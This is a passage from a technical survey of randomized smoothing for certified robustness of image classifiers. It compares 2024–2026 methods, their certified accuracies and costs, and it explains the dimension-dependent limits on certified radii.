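Fu and Wang also propose a version for models whose weights are hidden. A small network generates a faint pattern that the defender adds to the image, and training adjusts the pattern using only the hidden model's answers. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, this reached 83%, compared with 60% for a conventional denoiser. But the radius theorem covers only changes made to the image after the pattern is added, and in their formula the pattern depends on the image and is added before the noise. An attacker who alters the original image therefore also alters the pattern, and the two changes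 together may exceed the certified radius even when the first alone does not.

Deng and colleagues add a certifying adapter to a frozen network. Both receive the same noisy image, the adapter's output is added to the network's features, and a newly trained final layer classifies the sum. For transformers, the adapter is a LoRA module with a few hundred thousand parameters. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it is the body of a ResNet-18, which is several times larger than the network it adapts. Without a denoiser, the largest transformer certified 75.4% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 65.1% at 1.0 and 36.7% at 2.0. These figures are about 5, 13 and 5 percentage points higher than those for the BEiT of similar size that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on noise.

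Each adapter suits one noise level, so Deng and colleagues also combined three adapters in one model for cases where the noise level is unknown. On ImageNet, the combined model was 2.5 to 4.3 points less accurate than the single adapter for that noise level. But in smoothing, the defender adds the noise and so knows σ, which makes it simpler to store all three adapters and load the right one.

Both papers also report CIFAR-10 results far above everyone else's. Fu and Wang report 98.2%, but their table compares their accuracy at noise level 0.25 with other methods' certified accuracy at radius 0.25, which is a different quantity. Deng and colleagues report 92.8% at radius 1.0 with a transformer, while fine-tuned denoised smoothing reaches 35.5% at that radius. They do not state the image size at which they add noise, but they may have added it after enlarging the 32-by-32 images to the 224-by-224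 size that such transformers usually take, which could explain the gap. Repeating each pixel 49 times makes any change seven times larger in ℓ2 norm, so a radius of 1.0 on the enlarged image would cover only 0.14 on the original.

### One network that denoises and classifies

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, aim to match diffusion methods with a single network that never produces a clean image. They train a vision transformer so that its representation of an image (the list of numbers it computes before choosing a class) stays constant as noise increases.

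Pretraining, which needs no labels, adds the same noise vector to an image at two neighbouring strengths, for example 0.50 and 0.45. The network has to give the two versions similar representations and keep them apart from the representations of other images. Matching a very noisy image directly to a clean one would be hard, but matching neighbouring strengths is easy, and a series of these matches links heavy noise to no noise. A second objective does the same with cropped and recoloured versions of clean images, because without it the network tended to settle on trivial representations.

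Lei and colleagues then fine-tune the network with labels at each noise level σ, using an objective that also rewards confident predictions and matching predictions on two noisy copies of an image. They found it hard to train a transformer with this objective alone, but training converged smoothly after pretraining.

For a fair comparison, they ran diffusion denoising themselves with a classifier the same size as their standard network, using 10,000 noisy copies per image for both methods. Their network certified 62.6% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 27.0% at radius 2.0, compared with 61.0% and 21.2% for diffusion denoising. It took 6 seconds per image, while diffusion denoising took almost four minutes. A deeper version of their network, using 100,000 copies, reached 64.0% and 32.6%. This was better than the original 2022 pipeline at radius 2.0 but worse at 0.5, though the pipeline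 used a much larger classifier. Their approach also lacks the original advantage of denoised smoothing, because the developer has to train a new model instead of certifying an existing one.

### The results side by side

The table compares these 2025 results with the unmodified pipeline of 2022 and the confidence-aware method of 2024. Every figure is certified accuracy in per cent, computed from votes on real noisy copies. Each result uses the best noise level for its radius. "Copies" gives the number of noisy copies per image, then the number of test images.

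| Method | Training | Outside data | Copies; images | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | | |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | None | ImageNet-21k | 100,000; 10,000 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 | – | – |
| Jang and colleagues, 2024 | All weights, selected denoised images | ImageNet-21k | 100,000; 10,000 | 80.3 | 68.4 | 39.9 | 24.2 | – |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | New network, noisy images | None stated | 100,000; 500 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 39.2 | – | – |
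| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuned on hard denoised images | Not stated | 10,000; 500 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 36.0 | 27.2 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | | | |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | None | Larger image collection | 10,000; 1,000 | – | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Jang and colleagues, 2024 | LoRA, selected denoised images | Two billion image-text pairs | 10,000; 1,000 | – | 71.9 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 39.4 |
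| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | New network, noisy images | None stated | 100,000; 500 | – | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuned on hard denoised images | Not stated | 10,000; 100 | – | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

The 46.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 is surprising for a ResNet-110 with fewer than two million parameters. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-110 behind a diffusion model and certified 38.3% at that radius, using ten times as many noisy copies and twice as many test images. Sampling error is unlikely to explain an eight-point gap between such similar experiments, so the higher result should be repeated on the full test set.

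On ImageNet, training adds little at radius 0.5 and up to ten points at 1.0 and 2.0, where denoising errors are worst. The 2025 results are not clearly better than those from 2023. At radius 1.0, DiffSmooth certified 63.2% in 2023. DMAE, a transformer that learns to reconstruct images from noisy and partly hidden copies, reached 64.6% the same year, according to a comparison by Deng and colleagues. Their own adapters reached 65.1% in 2024, and Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 64% in 2025. The four methods train different parts of the system on different data, but their results are within two points of each other.

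## Reducing the number of model runs

The certified accuracies compared so far required 10,000 or 100,000 runs of the model for every test image. These runs take a minute or two with a small classifier, but a diffusion model makes each run much slower. Some methods reduce the number of runs while keeping the guarantee for each input, but the largest reduction requires giving up that guarantee.

### How long one certificate takes

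In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, or about a thousandth of a second for each run of their ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion pipeline of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 images a second on one A100 graphics processor, so 100,000 noisy copies of an image take about two minutes.

They give an ImageNet latency of "1.5 seconds per image" at a batch size of 32, so the processor handles 32 images together, but it is unclear whether the 1.5 seconds covers one image or the whole batch. A certificate from 10,000 copies of an image would take 4.2 hours in the first case and about 8 minutes in the second. Two later groups timed similar pipelines, also with 10,000 copies per image.

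| ImageNet pipeline | Processors | Time per certificate | Processor-seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and Shin | 8 V100 | about 5 minutes | 0.24 |
| Jang and colleagues | 8 RTX 3090 | about 4 minutes | 0.19 |
| Carlini and colleagues, if 1.5 s is per batch | 1 A100 | 8 minutes | 0.05 |
| Carlini and colleagues, if 1.5 s is per image | 1 A100 | 4.2 hours | 1.5 |

The 1.5 seconds is almost certainly the time per batch, so a certificate takes about 8 minutes on one A100. Read this way, the figure makes the A100 four to five times faster than the other two processors, whereas a time per image would make it six to eight times slower, although it is the most powerful of the three.

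### Testing a model once and certifying every query

A researcher who wants to report certified accuracy has to certify a sample of test images only once. At 8 minutes per image, certifying 1,000 ImageNet images takes about five and a half days on one A100 for each noise level, which is feasible for a laboratory.

The resulting percentage doesn't show whether the answer for a new image is safe, so a system that needs to know this has to certify each query as it arrives. The certificate still works if the received image already contains a perturbation. If an attacker moved the image by less than r, the original lies within r of the received image, so a certificate of radius r for the received image also covers the original, and g gives both the same answer.

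At 8 minutes per certificate, a service with a million queries a day would need about 5,400 A100s to certify all of them. Running PREDICT with 100 copies per query would take 54 A100s, and a single run per query would keep one A100 busy for about half the day. Many services could use PREDICT alone, since g is just as robust when the radius hasn't been computed, but they couldn't tell which answers are certified.

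### Accepting a smaller radius

The simplest way to reduce the number of model runs is to draw fewer copies, but this also shrinks the certified radius. In the hummingbird example, the radius falls from 1.145 to 0.99 with 1,000 copies and to 0.67 with 100. For an image whose top class gets 80% of the votes at the same σ, it falls from 0.41 to 0.35 with 1,000 copies and to 0.20 with 100.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive formulas for how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples, without the uniform distribution that their 2024 analysis assumed. They conclude that the usual number of samples can be cut by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with minimal loss. The two examples above support the hundredfold cut much better than the thousandfold one, which reduces the first radius by about 40% and the second by half.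 But 100,000 runs per input are infeasible anyway for the models they have in mind, which generate text from an image and a prompt.

The pointwise guarantee still holds with fewer model runs, because the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for any number of votes. The procedure that Seferis and colleagues published needs one correction, because it uses the same votes to pick the class and to bound its share, instead of drawing separate samples as CERTIFY does.

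### Stopping when the vote is clear

Users often need to know only whether an image is robust at a set radius r, not the largest radius that the votes support. It is robust at r if p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ), which is 69% for r = 0.5 and σ = 1. If the first few dozen votes all agree, drawing another 99,900 is unnecessary. But checking an ordinary confidence bound repeatedly as votes come in can push the failure probability above α.

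A confidence sequence gives an interval for p_A after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of the intervals contain the true value. The analyst can therefore check the interval after each vote and stop at any time. Voráček constructs such sequences in two ways. One recomputes the usual bounds only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and allows the k-th check a failure probability of α/(k(k+1)). These probabilities sum to at most α, however long the sampling continues.

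The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. To test whether the top-class probability could equal some value p:

1. Offer odds that would be fair if it did. Money on the top class pays back 1/p times the stake when the next vote goes to that class, and money on "any other class" pays back 1/(1 − p) times the stake when it doesn't.
2. Before each vote, divide all the money between the two outcomes according to the votes so far. If the top class has won H of t votes, put the fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) on it.
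3. Rule out p once the money has grown by a factor of 1/α.

If p is the true value, the game is fair, and Ville's inequality limits the probability that the money ever grows by a factor of 1/α to at most α. For r = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, 25 unanimous votes multiply the money a thousandfold. The image is then certified after 25 model runs, plus the small first sample that picked the class.

Voráček compared both constructions with an earlier adaptive method from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021). That method tries 100 copies, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 if necessary, and gives each attempt a quarter of α. The table gives the average number of runs needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is robust at each radius, with σ = 1.

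| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed sample sizes | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Checks at powers of two | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

All three keep the pointwise guarantee at the same α and use, on average, less than a twentieth of the usual 100,000 runs. Some images need far more runs than the average, though. If an image's true share is 70% and the threshold is 69%, even the best possible test needs about 40,000 votes. An attacker could submit such images deliberately, so a deployed system would need to cap the number of runs and abstain when it reaches the cap.

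The saving is much smaller for anyone who wants the radius itself. Input-specific sampling, which Chen, Li and others proposed in 2022, first makes a rough estimate of p_A and then chooses how many copies to draw so that the radius shrinks by no more than a set amount. Voráček points out that this limit is only approximate. The certificate is still valid if the final count uses fresh noise and a sample size fixed before it starts. A confidence sequence can meet such a limit exactly by running until the interval is narrow enough. But in Voráček's test, the betting method needed about 47,000 runs per image to narrow the interval to 0.02, and about 200,000, twice the usual fixed sample, to narrow it to 0.01.

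Early stopping can also reduce the number of model runs within the base classifier when it is an ensemble. Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took Horváth and colleagues 4 hours with one ResNet-110 and 41 hours with an ensemble of ten. Their K-consensus rule runs the networks one at a time and stops if the first K predict the same class. The rule is part of the base classifier f, so the radius theorem still holds.

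### Reusing earlier work

Developers often prune a model (remove some of its weights) or quantize it (store the weights with fewer digits) so that it needs fewer computing resources. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, warn that this changes the model, so the old guarantees may no longer hold. Certifying the smaller model from scratch would restore them but would require the full number of model runs again.

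Incremental randomized smoothing, a 2024 method by Ugare and others, reuses a model's certificate to certify a modified version of the model. The developer runs the new model on noisy copies of the input that the old model has already classified, and counts the disagreements. If the old model returns the top class with probability at least p_low, and the two models disagree on at most a share d of noisy copies, the new model returns that class with probability at least p_low − d. Disagreements are rare when the change to the model is small, and bounding the probability of a rare event tightly takes few samples.

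Suppose the old model gave the top class 80,000 of 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5, which certifies a radius of 0.41. If the new model disagrees with it on 5 of 1,000 copies, d is below 1.7% at α = 0.001, and the new model's certified radius is 0.39. Using only the new model's 1,000 runs, with 80% of the votes for the top class, would certify a radius of only 0.35. The guarantee is still pointwise, but it requires both bounds to hold, so the failure probability rises to 0.2% unless the developer divides α between them.

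This works only for images that already have a certificate, so it suits a developer who retests a modified model on the same images. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) instead deals with changes to the class descriptions. Users of these models can write the descriptions themselves, and each new set makes a new classifier that needs its own certificate.

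### A cheap test with an average error rate

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a proxy certificate that decides whether to certify an input after a single run. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the model, and approves the input if the model's score for the predicted class is above a threshold. A high score on one noisy copy proves nothing about that image. The guarantee comes from the way the developer sets the threshold:

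1. Choose a radius r and a tolerance, such as 5%. The tolerance limits how often, on average over future inputs, the proxy approves an input on which a perturbation has changed the answer.
2. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images from the same source as the future inputs, leaving out any that the model saw in training.
3. Run the full smoothing certificate on each of them. No perturbation within r can change the answer on an image that passes, so the proxy can safely approve it.
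4. Run the proxy on one noisy copy of each image that fails, and record the score.
5. Set the threshold as low as possible while still approving few enough of the images that failed.

"Few enough" must mean less than 5%, because an attacker can also push the score up. The proxy approves or rejects each noisy input, so the reasoning behind the radius theorem applies to it. If it approves a share β of the noisy copies of a clean image, moving the image by r can raise that share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ). This function is concave, so its average over many images is no larger than its value at the average β. Setting that value to 5%, with r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, and solving for the average β gives a limit of 2.7% on clean images. The calculation also counts one extra error for the future input. With 500 calibration images, the proxy may therefore approve at most 12 that failed the full certificate.

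The system labels an input by majority vote over 50 noisy copies and then runs the proxy once, for a total of 51 runs. With the fallback option, it sends every input the proxy rejects to the full certificate, which takes another 1,950 runs each. The table gives the ImageNet results at radius 0.14 for a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5. The certified ratio is the share of all images that receive a certificate, whether or not the label is correct. The last row shows a network built for deterministic certification.

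| Method | Runs per image | Certified ratio | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70.06% | 56.08% | pointwise |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.11% | 48.53% | marginal |
| Proxy with fallback | 829 | 72.35% | – | marginal |
| Sensitivity-bounded network (2023) | 1 | – | 35.0% | pointwise |

The proxy alone uses about a fortieth of the runs and certifies four fifths as many images. With the fallback, the ratio is 2.29 percentage points higher than for ordinary smoothing. This is not an improvement, because the difference is exactly the proxy's measured error rate, the share of images that passed the proxy but failed the full certificate.

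The average of 829 runs looks slightly too low. It was calculated with the proxy rejecting 39.9% of images, but a certified ratio of 56.11% implies that it rejects 43.9%, which would raise the average to about 907. The two rejection rates probably come from different experimental runs.

The method works best at small radii. At radius 0.5, the proxy alone certifies 29.0% of images, compared with 54.7% for ordinary smoothing, and the fallback version needs 1,512 runs. At 0.75, the proxy certifies no images because the limit on clean images is too strict. Calibrating with more runs improves these results. For a diffusion denoiser followed by BEiT, Zargarbashi and colleagues estimated each image's β directly by drawing 20,000 noisy copies of each of 400 calibration images. This raised the proxy's certified ratio at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary smoothing, and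 made certification possible at radius 0.75. The calibration took 8 million extra runs, as many as certifying 800 images in full at 10,000 runs each, but the developer has to do it only once.

### What a marginal guarantee gives up

In ordinary smoothing, the failure probability α applies to each input separately, even if the image is unusual. A marginal guarantee also averages over the inputs, so a proxy with a 5% tolerance could be wrong every time about one image in twenty and never about the rest.

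This matters most when the attacker can choose the image. The guarantee covers an attacker who knows the model and finds the worst perturbation of each image, but only if the images come from the same source as the calibration set. It does not cover an attacker who can search for an image on which the proxy fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method to audit datasets, monitor robustness and process content in large volumes. The last use is doubtful when people trying to get past a filter choose what to upload.

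In their CIFAR-10 measurements, error rates varied by class and by score. At radius 0.12, the limit on clean images was 2.97% and the average error rate was 2.80%, but the rate was 3.46% for trucks and 2.08% for dogs. The differences between classes were larger among approved images alone, where the full certificate did not support about 12% of approvals for cats and deer, compared with 4% for ships. Most errors had scores just above the threshold, where about one approval in ten lacked support, compared with one in a thousand in the top tenth of scores. An unsupported approval does not always mean the image is vulnerable, since the full certificate misses some robust images. A developer could set a separate threshold for each class, but this would require many more calibration images.

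The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration images, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Over 500 random sets of 500 images, the error rate at radius 0.12 averaged 2.80% with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points, so it exceeded the limit for many of the sets. With 5,000 images per set, the standard deviation fell to 0.34 points. If the inputs change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner, the developer has to calibrate again.

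In a test that met the method's assumptions, Zargarbashi and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images with an attack designed for smoothed classifiers. The proxy's average error rate was at most 1.9% at every radius they tested, well below the 5% tolerance.

### Compared with a network that needs one run

The sensitivity-bounded network in the table certifies 35.0% of ImageNet images correctly at radius 0.14 with one run and no random noise. Smoothing can use an ordinary architecture, and with a ResNet-50 it certifies 56.08% at the same radius, 21 percentage points more, but it needs 2,000 runs per image and has a small failure probability. The two networks differ in architecture, training and method of proof, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

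The gap is also closing. LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter network from 2026, certifies 41.2% at the same radius, 15 points below smoothing. Counting runs understates how much computation LipNeXt needs, because one run of it takes far more than one run of a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters.

The proxy's 48.53% lies between the results for the deterministic networks and full smoothing, but its marginal guarantee is weaker than either of theirs. Deterministic certification loses even more accuracy with vision transformers. The two deterministic transformers that Zargarbashi and colleagues list certify 21.7% and 17.3% at radius 0.14, while their smoothed transformer, with a denoiser in front and 10,000 runs per image, certifies 55.2% at the larger radius of 0.25.

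## How large the certified radii are, and what limits them

Most published radii for images lie between 0.25 and 3. With pixel values scaled from 0–255 to 0–1, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 can move one colour channel of one pixel across its full range. Turning a pixel from black to white takes a change of √3, or about 1.73, because all three channels move by 1. A certificate of radius 3.0 covers any change confined to two pixels.

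### Converting the radius to ℓ∞

An attacker can also spread a change over the whole image. If each of the d values moves by e, the change has an ℓ2 norm of e√d, the largest possible for an ℓ∞ norm of e. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every change with an ℓ∞ norm below R/√d.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1/388, or 0.0026, which is about two thirds of one intensity level on the 0 to 255 scale. Image files store whole levels, so the smallest possible change to a value is one level. The certificate covers one-level changes to any 65,024 of the values, or 43% of them, but not to all of them at once.

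CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is 55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/55.4, or 0.0090, which is 2.3 pixel levels. The table gives the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius in levels.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 13.8 | 2.0 |

Researchers who test ℓ∞ attacks usually allow each pixel value to change by up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Certifying against these changes would require ℓ2 radii of 1.74 and 6.09. On CIFAR-10, the highest figures in the earlier comparison were 36.0% at radius 1.5 and 27.2% at 2.0, so smoothing can certify perhaps 30% of images against the usual ℓ∞ attack. On ImageNet, 6.09 is about twice the largest radius in any of the results above. With 100,000 votes, reaching 6.09 would require σ of at least 1.6, even if every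 vote agreed.

### Why other kinds of noise don't help

The conversion looks wasteful, since it starts from noise suited to ℓ2. Perhaps noise designed for ℓ∞ could do better. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that it can't do much better for a broad class of noise. They consider noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same distribution. For any p above 2, the largest ℓp radius that the vote shares can certify shrinks with the dimension d at least as fast as

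1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as in the conversion above. Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best possible noise in a family of distributions that generalizes the Gaussian.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose the classifier f returns class A whenever the average pixel value is below some cutoff, and A gets 99% of the votes at x.

1. The attacker raises every value by e, so the average also rises by e.
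2. Averaging d independent noise values leaves a standard deviation of only σ/√d, so even a small e stands out from the noise.
3. Whatever the shape of the noise, the cutoff lies at most 9.95 of these small standard deviations above the mean, and the median at most one below it.
4. A value of e just above 11σ/√d therefore always pushes A below half of the votes.

Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 2.33σ/√d from the same 99% vote. Other noise with the same σ can therefore certify a radius at most 4.7 times as large, and usually far less. For noise of a fixed shape, the advantage over Gaussian noise disappears as images get larger, because the average of many independent values is nearly Gaussian whatever their distribution.

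This argument compares distributions with the same σ, and some other noise might damage an image less at that σ. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives a lower bound on the noise a certificate needs, which holds for any noise distribution, including one that links the noise in different pixels. If the noise protects every possible base classifier up to an ℓ∞ radius of ε, its typical size must grow in proportion to ε√d on 99% of the pixels, for a given lead of the top class. Blum, Dick and colleagues conclude that in large images the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information.

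With Gaussian noise and a 99% vote, certifying an ImageNet image against changes of up to 4/255 in every pixel value requires σ = 2.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The same certificate on CIFAR-10 requires only σ = 0.37.

### A separate limit for ℓ2

In ℓ2, the radius formula for Gaussian noise doesn't contain d, so it is surprising to read that ℓ2 certificates also suffer from high dimension. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, proved such a limit for any noise distribution that is continuous and symmetric about the origin, which means that a noise vector z is exactly as likely as −z. The certified radius at any input is less than

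(5/√d) · L,

where L is a length that depends on the vote. Slightly more than a share p_A of all noise vectors are shorter than L (the exact share is p_A divided by 1 − 0.0000005).

The bound usually doesn't shrink as d grows, despite its factor of 1/√d, because L grows too. A Gaussian noise vector has a length of about σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel and the bound is about 5σ in any dimension. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the bound is 2.6 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on ImageNet, while the certified radius is 1.16 on both. The bound shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. Wu and colleagues plot an example that keeps it fixed by setting σ = 1/√d. On ImageNet, that is about two thirds of a level per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, which is less noise than anyone uses to smooth an ImageNet classifier.

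The theorem implies that certifying a fixed ℓ2 radius requires longer noise vectors as the dimension rises. This is a limit if the classifier can't recognize images under that much noise. Wu and colleagues explain that training on noisy images eases some of the limits in practice. They also extend the bound to ℓp norms with p above 2, for noise that is the same in every direction. For Gaussian noise, the extended bound shrinks at the rate that Kumar and colleagues found.

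### Whether larger images make up for it

Cohen and colleagues anticipated this worry in 2019, arguing that larger images tolerate more noise because averaging blocks of pixels removes much of it. They proved that, in the ideal case, doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ without changing the votes, which doubles the certified radius.

Even in this ideal case, the larger radius does not cover a larger change to the picture. Doubling the width and height of a perturbed image also doubles the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. The square root of d doubles along with the ℓ2 radius, so the ℓ∞ radius does not change. By this argument, higher resolution alone need not make a certificate worse, provided that σ rises with it.

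Real datasets don't follow this rule very closely. Kumar and colleagues found that it held when they rescaled CIFAR-10 images, but not when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet. ImageNet images are seven times as wide, so by the rule, noise of σ = 1.0 should be about as harmful there as σ = 0.14 is on CIFAR-10. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, however, a CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.12 labelled 83% of images correctly, while an ImageNet classifier at σ = 1.0 labelled only 44% correctly.

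Newer models show the same thing. The fine-tuning method of Jang and colleagues certified 39.9% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0 and 39.4% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0. The ImageNet radius is twice as large, not seven times as the rule predicts, and in ℓ∞ terms the radius falls from 4.6 levels on CIFAR-10 to 1.3 on ImageNet. The two datasets aren't fully comparable, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, but the extra classes are probably much of the reason the rule fails. Telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail, which is lost when heavy noise forces the classifier to average neighbouring pixels.

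### Using more information than the vote share

These ℓp limits and the tightness of the radius formula apply to certificates computed only from vote shares under a single noise distribution. A method that uses other information about f can rule out the worst-case classifier and certify a larger radius.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* forms its second noise distribution by truncating the first to leave out vectors above a certain length. The worst-case classifier has a flat boundary and makes about as many errors on short noise vectors as on long ones, because a vector's length depends on all d coordinates while its position relative to the boundary depends on only one. If f makes no errors on the truncated noise, its boundary can't be flat. Its errors must lie beyond the cutoff in every direction, so a perturbation in one direction has to be much longer to reach many of them.

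Kumari and colleagues report that this method provably certifies ℓ2 radii that grow in proportion to √d, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant. The result depends on the strong assumption that f correctly classifies essentially all noise vectors below a certain length. It also uses a generalized Gaussian distribution whose vectors vary more in length than ordinary Gaussian ones, and the second vote requires more model runs.

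The generalized noise does little to enlarge the certified radius without the second vote. In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) derived the ordinary certified radius for one family of this noise and found that it converges to the standard Gaussian formula as the dimension grows.

Other methods also measure how quickly the vote share changes when the input moves slightly. The flat worst-case boundary gives the steepest possible change, so a gentler slope rules it out. In the one-dimensional example above, where the true radius is infinite but the certificate is 0.1, the slope at x is zero. Kumari and colleagues note that measuring a real network's slope adds a lot of computation and that the possible gain is limited.

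#### Splitting the image in two

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, try to escape the limit by working in fewer dimensions. (Their method shares part of its name with the 2025 method that varies σ between images, but is otherwise different.) They take alternate pixels to make two smaller images that don't overlap, add noise to each, and give each to its own classifier. The system returns the class with the highest total vote share. If the top class has shares p₁ and p₂ in the two halves, the certified radius is

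R = (σ/√2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes in both halves, the certified radius R is 1.64, compared with 1.16 for ordinary smoothing. It is larger by a factor of √2 because the attacker has to overcome the combined lead of the two halves, and the smallest perturbation that does so is split equally between them.

The method assumes that neighbouring pixels are similar enough for each classifier to recognize the image from half of them. Where that is true, ordinary smoothing can get the same gain by the argument of Cohen and colleagues. Adding noise of √2·σ to the full image and averaging each pixel with its neighbour from the other half gives an image of half the size with noise σ. The votes are then the same as before, and the radius is again √2 times larger. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements over ordinary smoothing on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet,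 so the split may be easier to exploit in practice. But the limit still depends on dimension in the same way, since their bound falls as 1/√m + 1/√n for halves with m and n values, which is 2√2/√d when the halves are equal.

#### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that discarding some noisy copies and putting a class's share of the remaining votes into the usual radius formula can give a false certificate. A system could discard copies that fall outside the set of feasible inputs, or on which the classifier has low confidence. The remaining votes would often be closer to unanimous, which would give a larger radius, but the radius theorem applies to the class's share of all the original votes. If a system discards nine copies out of ten and one class gets 90% of the rest, that class has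 received only 9% of the original votes.

One simple counterexample has one-dimensional inputs and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which the classifier labels 0, and those above 1, which it labels 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at input 0, which is only 0.1 away.

Three repairs are possible, and each requires a filter and a classifier that stay the same when the input moves.

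- If the set of copies that the filter keeps is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the usual formula is valid for the filtered shares.
- For any other fixed filter, the developer can divide by all copies, including the discarded ones, and use the longer formula with both p_A and p_B. In the counterexample this gives exactly 0.1.
- If the developer can prove that the retained noise never spreads too widely in any direction, a different formula based on Rényi divergence gives a certificate from the filtered shares, often a larger one.

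Khilji and colleagues tested the last two methods on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the same ten classes. At radius 0.2, the divergence method correctly certified 892 images, dividing by all copies certified 725, and ordinary smoothing with no filter certified 948. At radius 0.5, the figures were 381, 0 and 529. Their work corrects certificates for systems that already filter, but it gives no reason to add a filter to get a larger radius.

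### A small certificate and a fragile model

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. When it is small, either the model is fragile or the bound is loose, and only an attack can help tell which. When Cohen and colleagues attacked certified images, they found adversarial examples within twice the certified radius for 53% of them. The attack took 20 steps of length 0.1 and used 1,000 noisy copies at each step to estimate the best direction.

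For those 53%, no method of proof could certify twice the radius for that model, whatever extra information it used. Larger ℓ2 certificates for them would require a better base classifier. Cohen and colleagues point out that the attack raised the classifier's average loss, which isn't the same as making another class win the vote. They left more effective attacks, which might have succeeded more often, to others.

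The test is much less informative about ℓ∞. An adversarial perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2R can fall mostly within a small part of the image, where individual values move by many levels. So a model with a guarantee of two thirds of a level could still resist ℓ∞ changes several times larger. The proof above used a classifier that depends only on average brightness. Few image classifiers resemble it, but the vote shares don't contain enough information to rule it out.

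Even a small certified radius can be a large improvement over no smoothing. When Cohen and colleagues attacked an ordinary network of the same architecture with DeepFool, a standard ℓ2 attack, the share of images the network still classified correctly was substantially lower than the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy.

### Changes that a norm ball leaves out

Many harmless changes to an image have ℓ2 norms far larger than any radius in the tables. Suppose a 224-by-224 image is black on the left and white on the right, and a small camera movement shifts the edge by one pixel. A column of 224 pixels changes from black to white in all three color channels, which gives a norm of √672, or about 26. Brightening a whole image by 10 levels gives a norm of about 15, and adding a 32-by-32-pixel sticker can give one of 55. A slight rotation moves every edge and can easily have a norm as large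 as that of the one-pixel shift.

An attacker who uses a printer or a camera has no reason to keep the changes to an image within the certified radius. An attacker who uploads a file can control every pixel, so small pixel changes are a realistic threat in that case. But even this attacker needs to keep the changes small only if a person will compare the image with the original.

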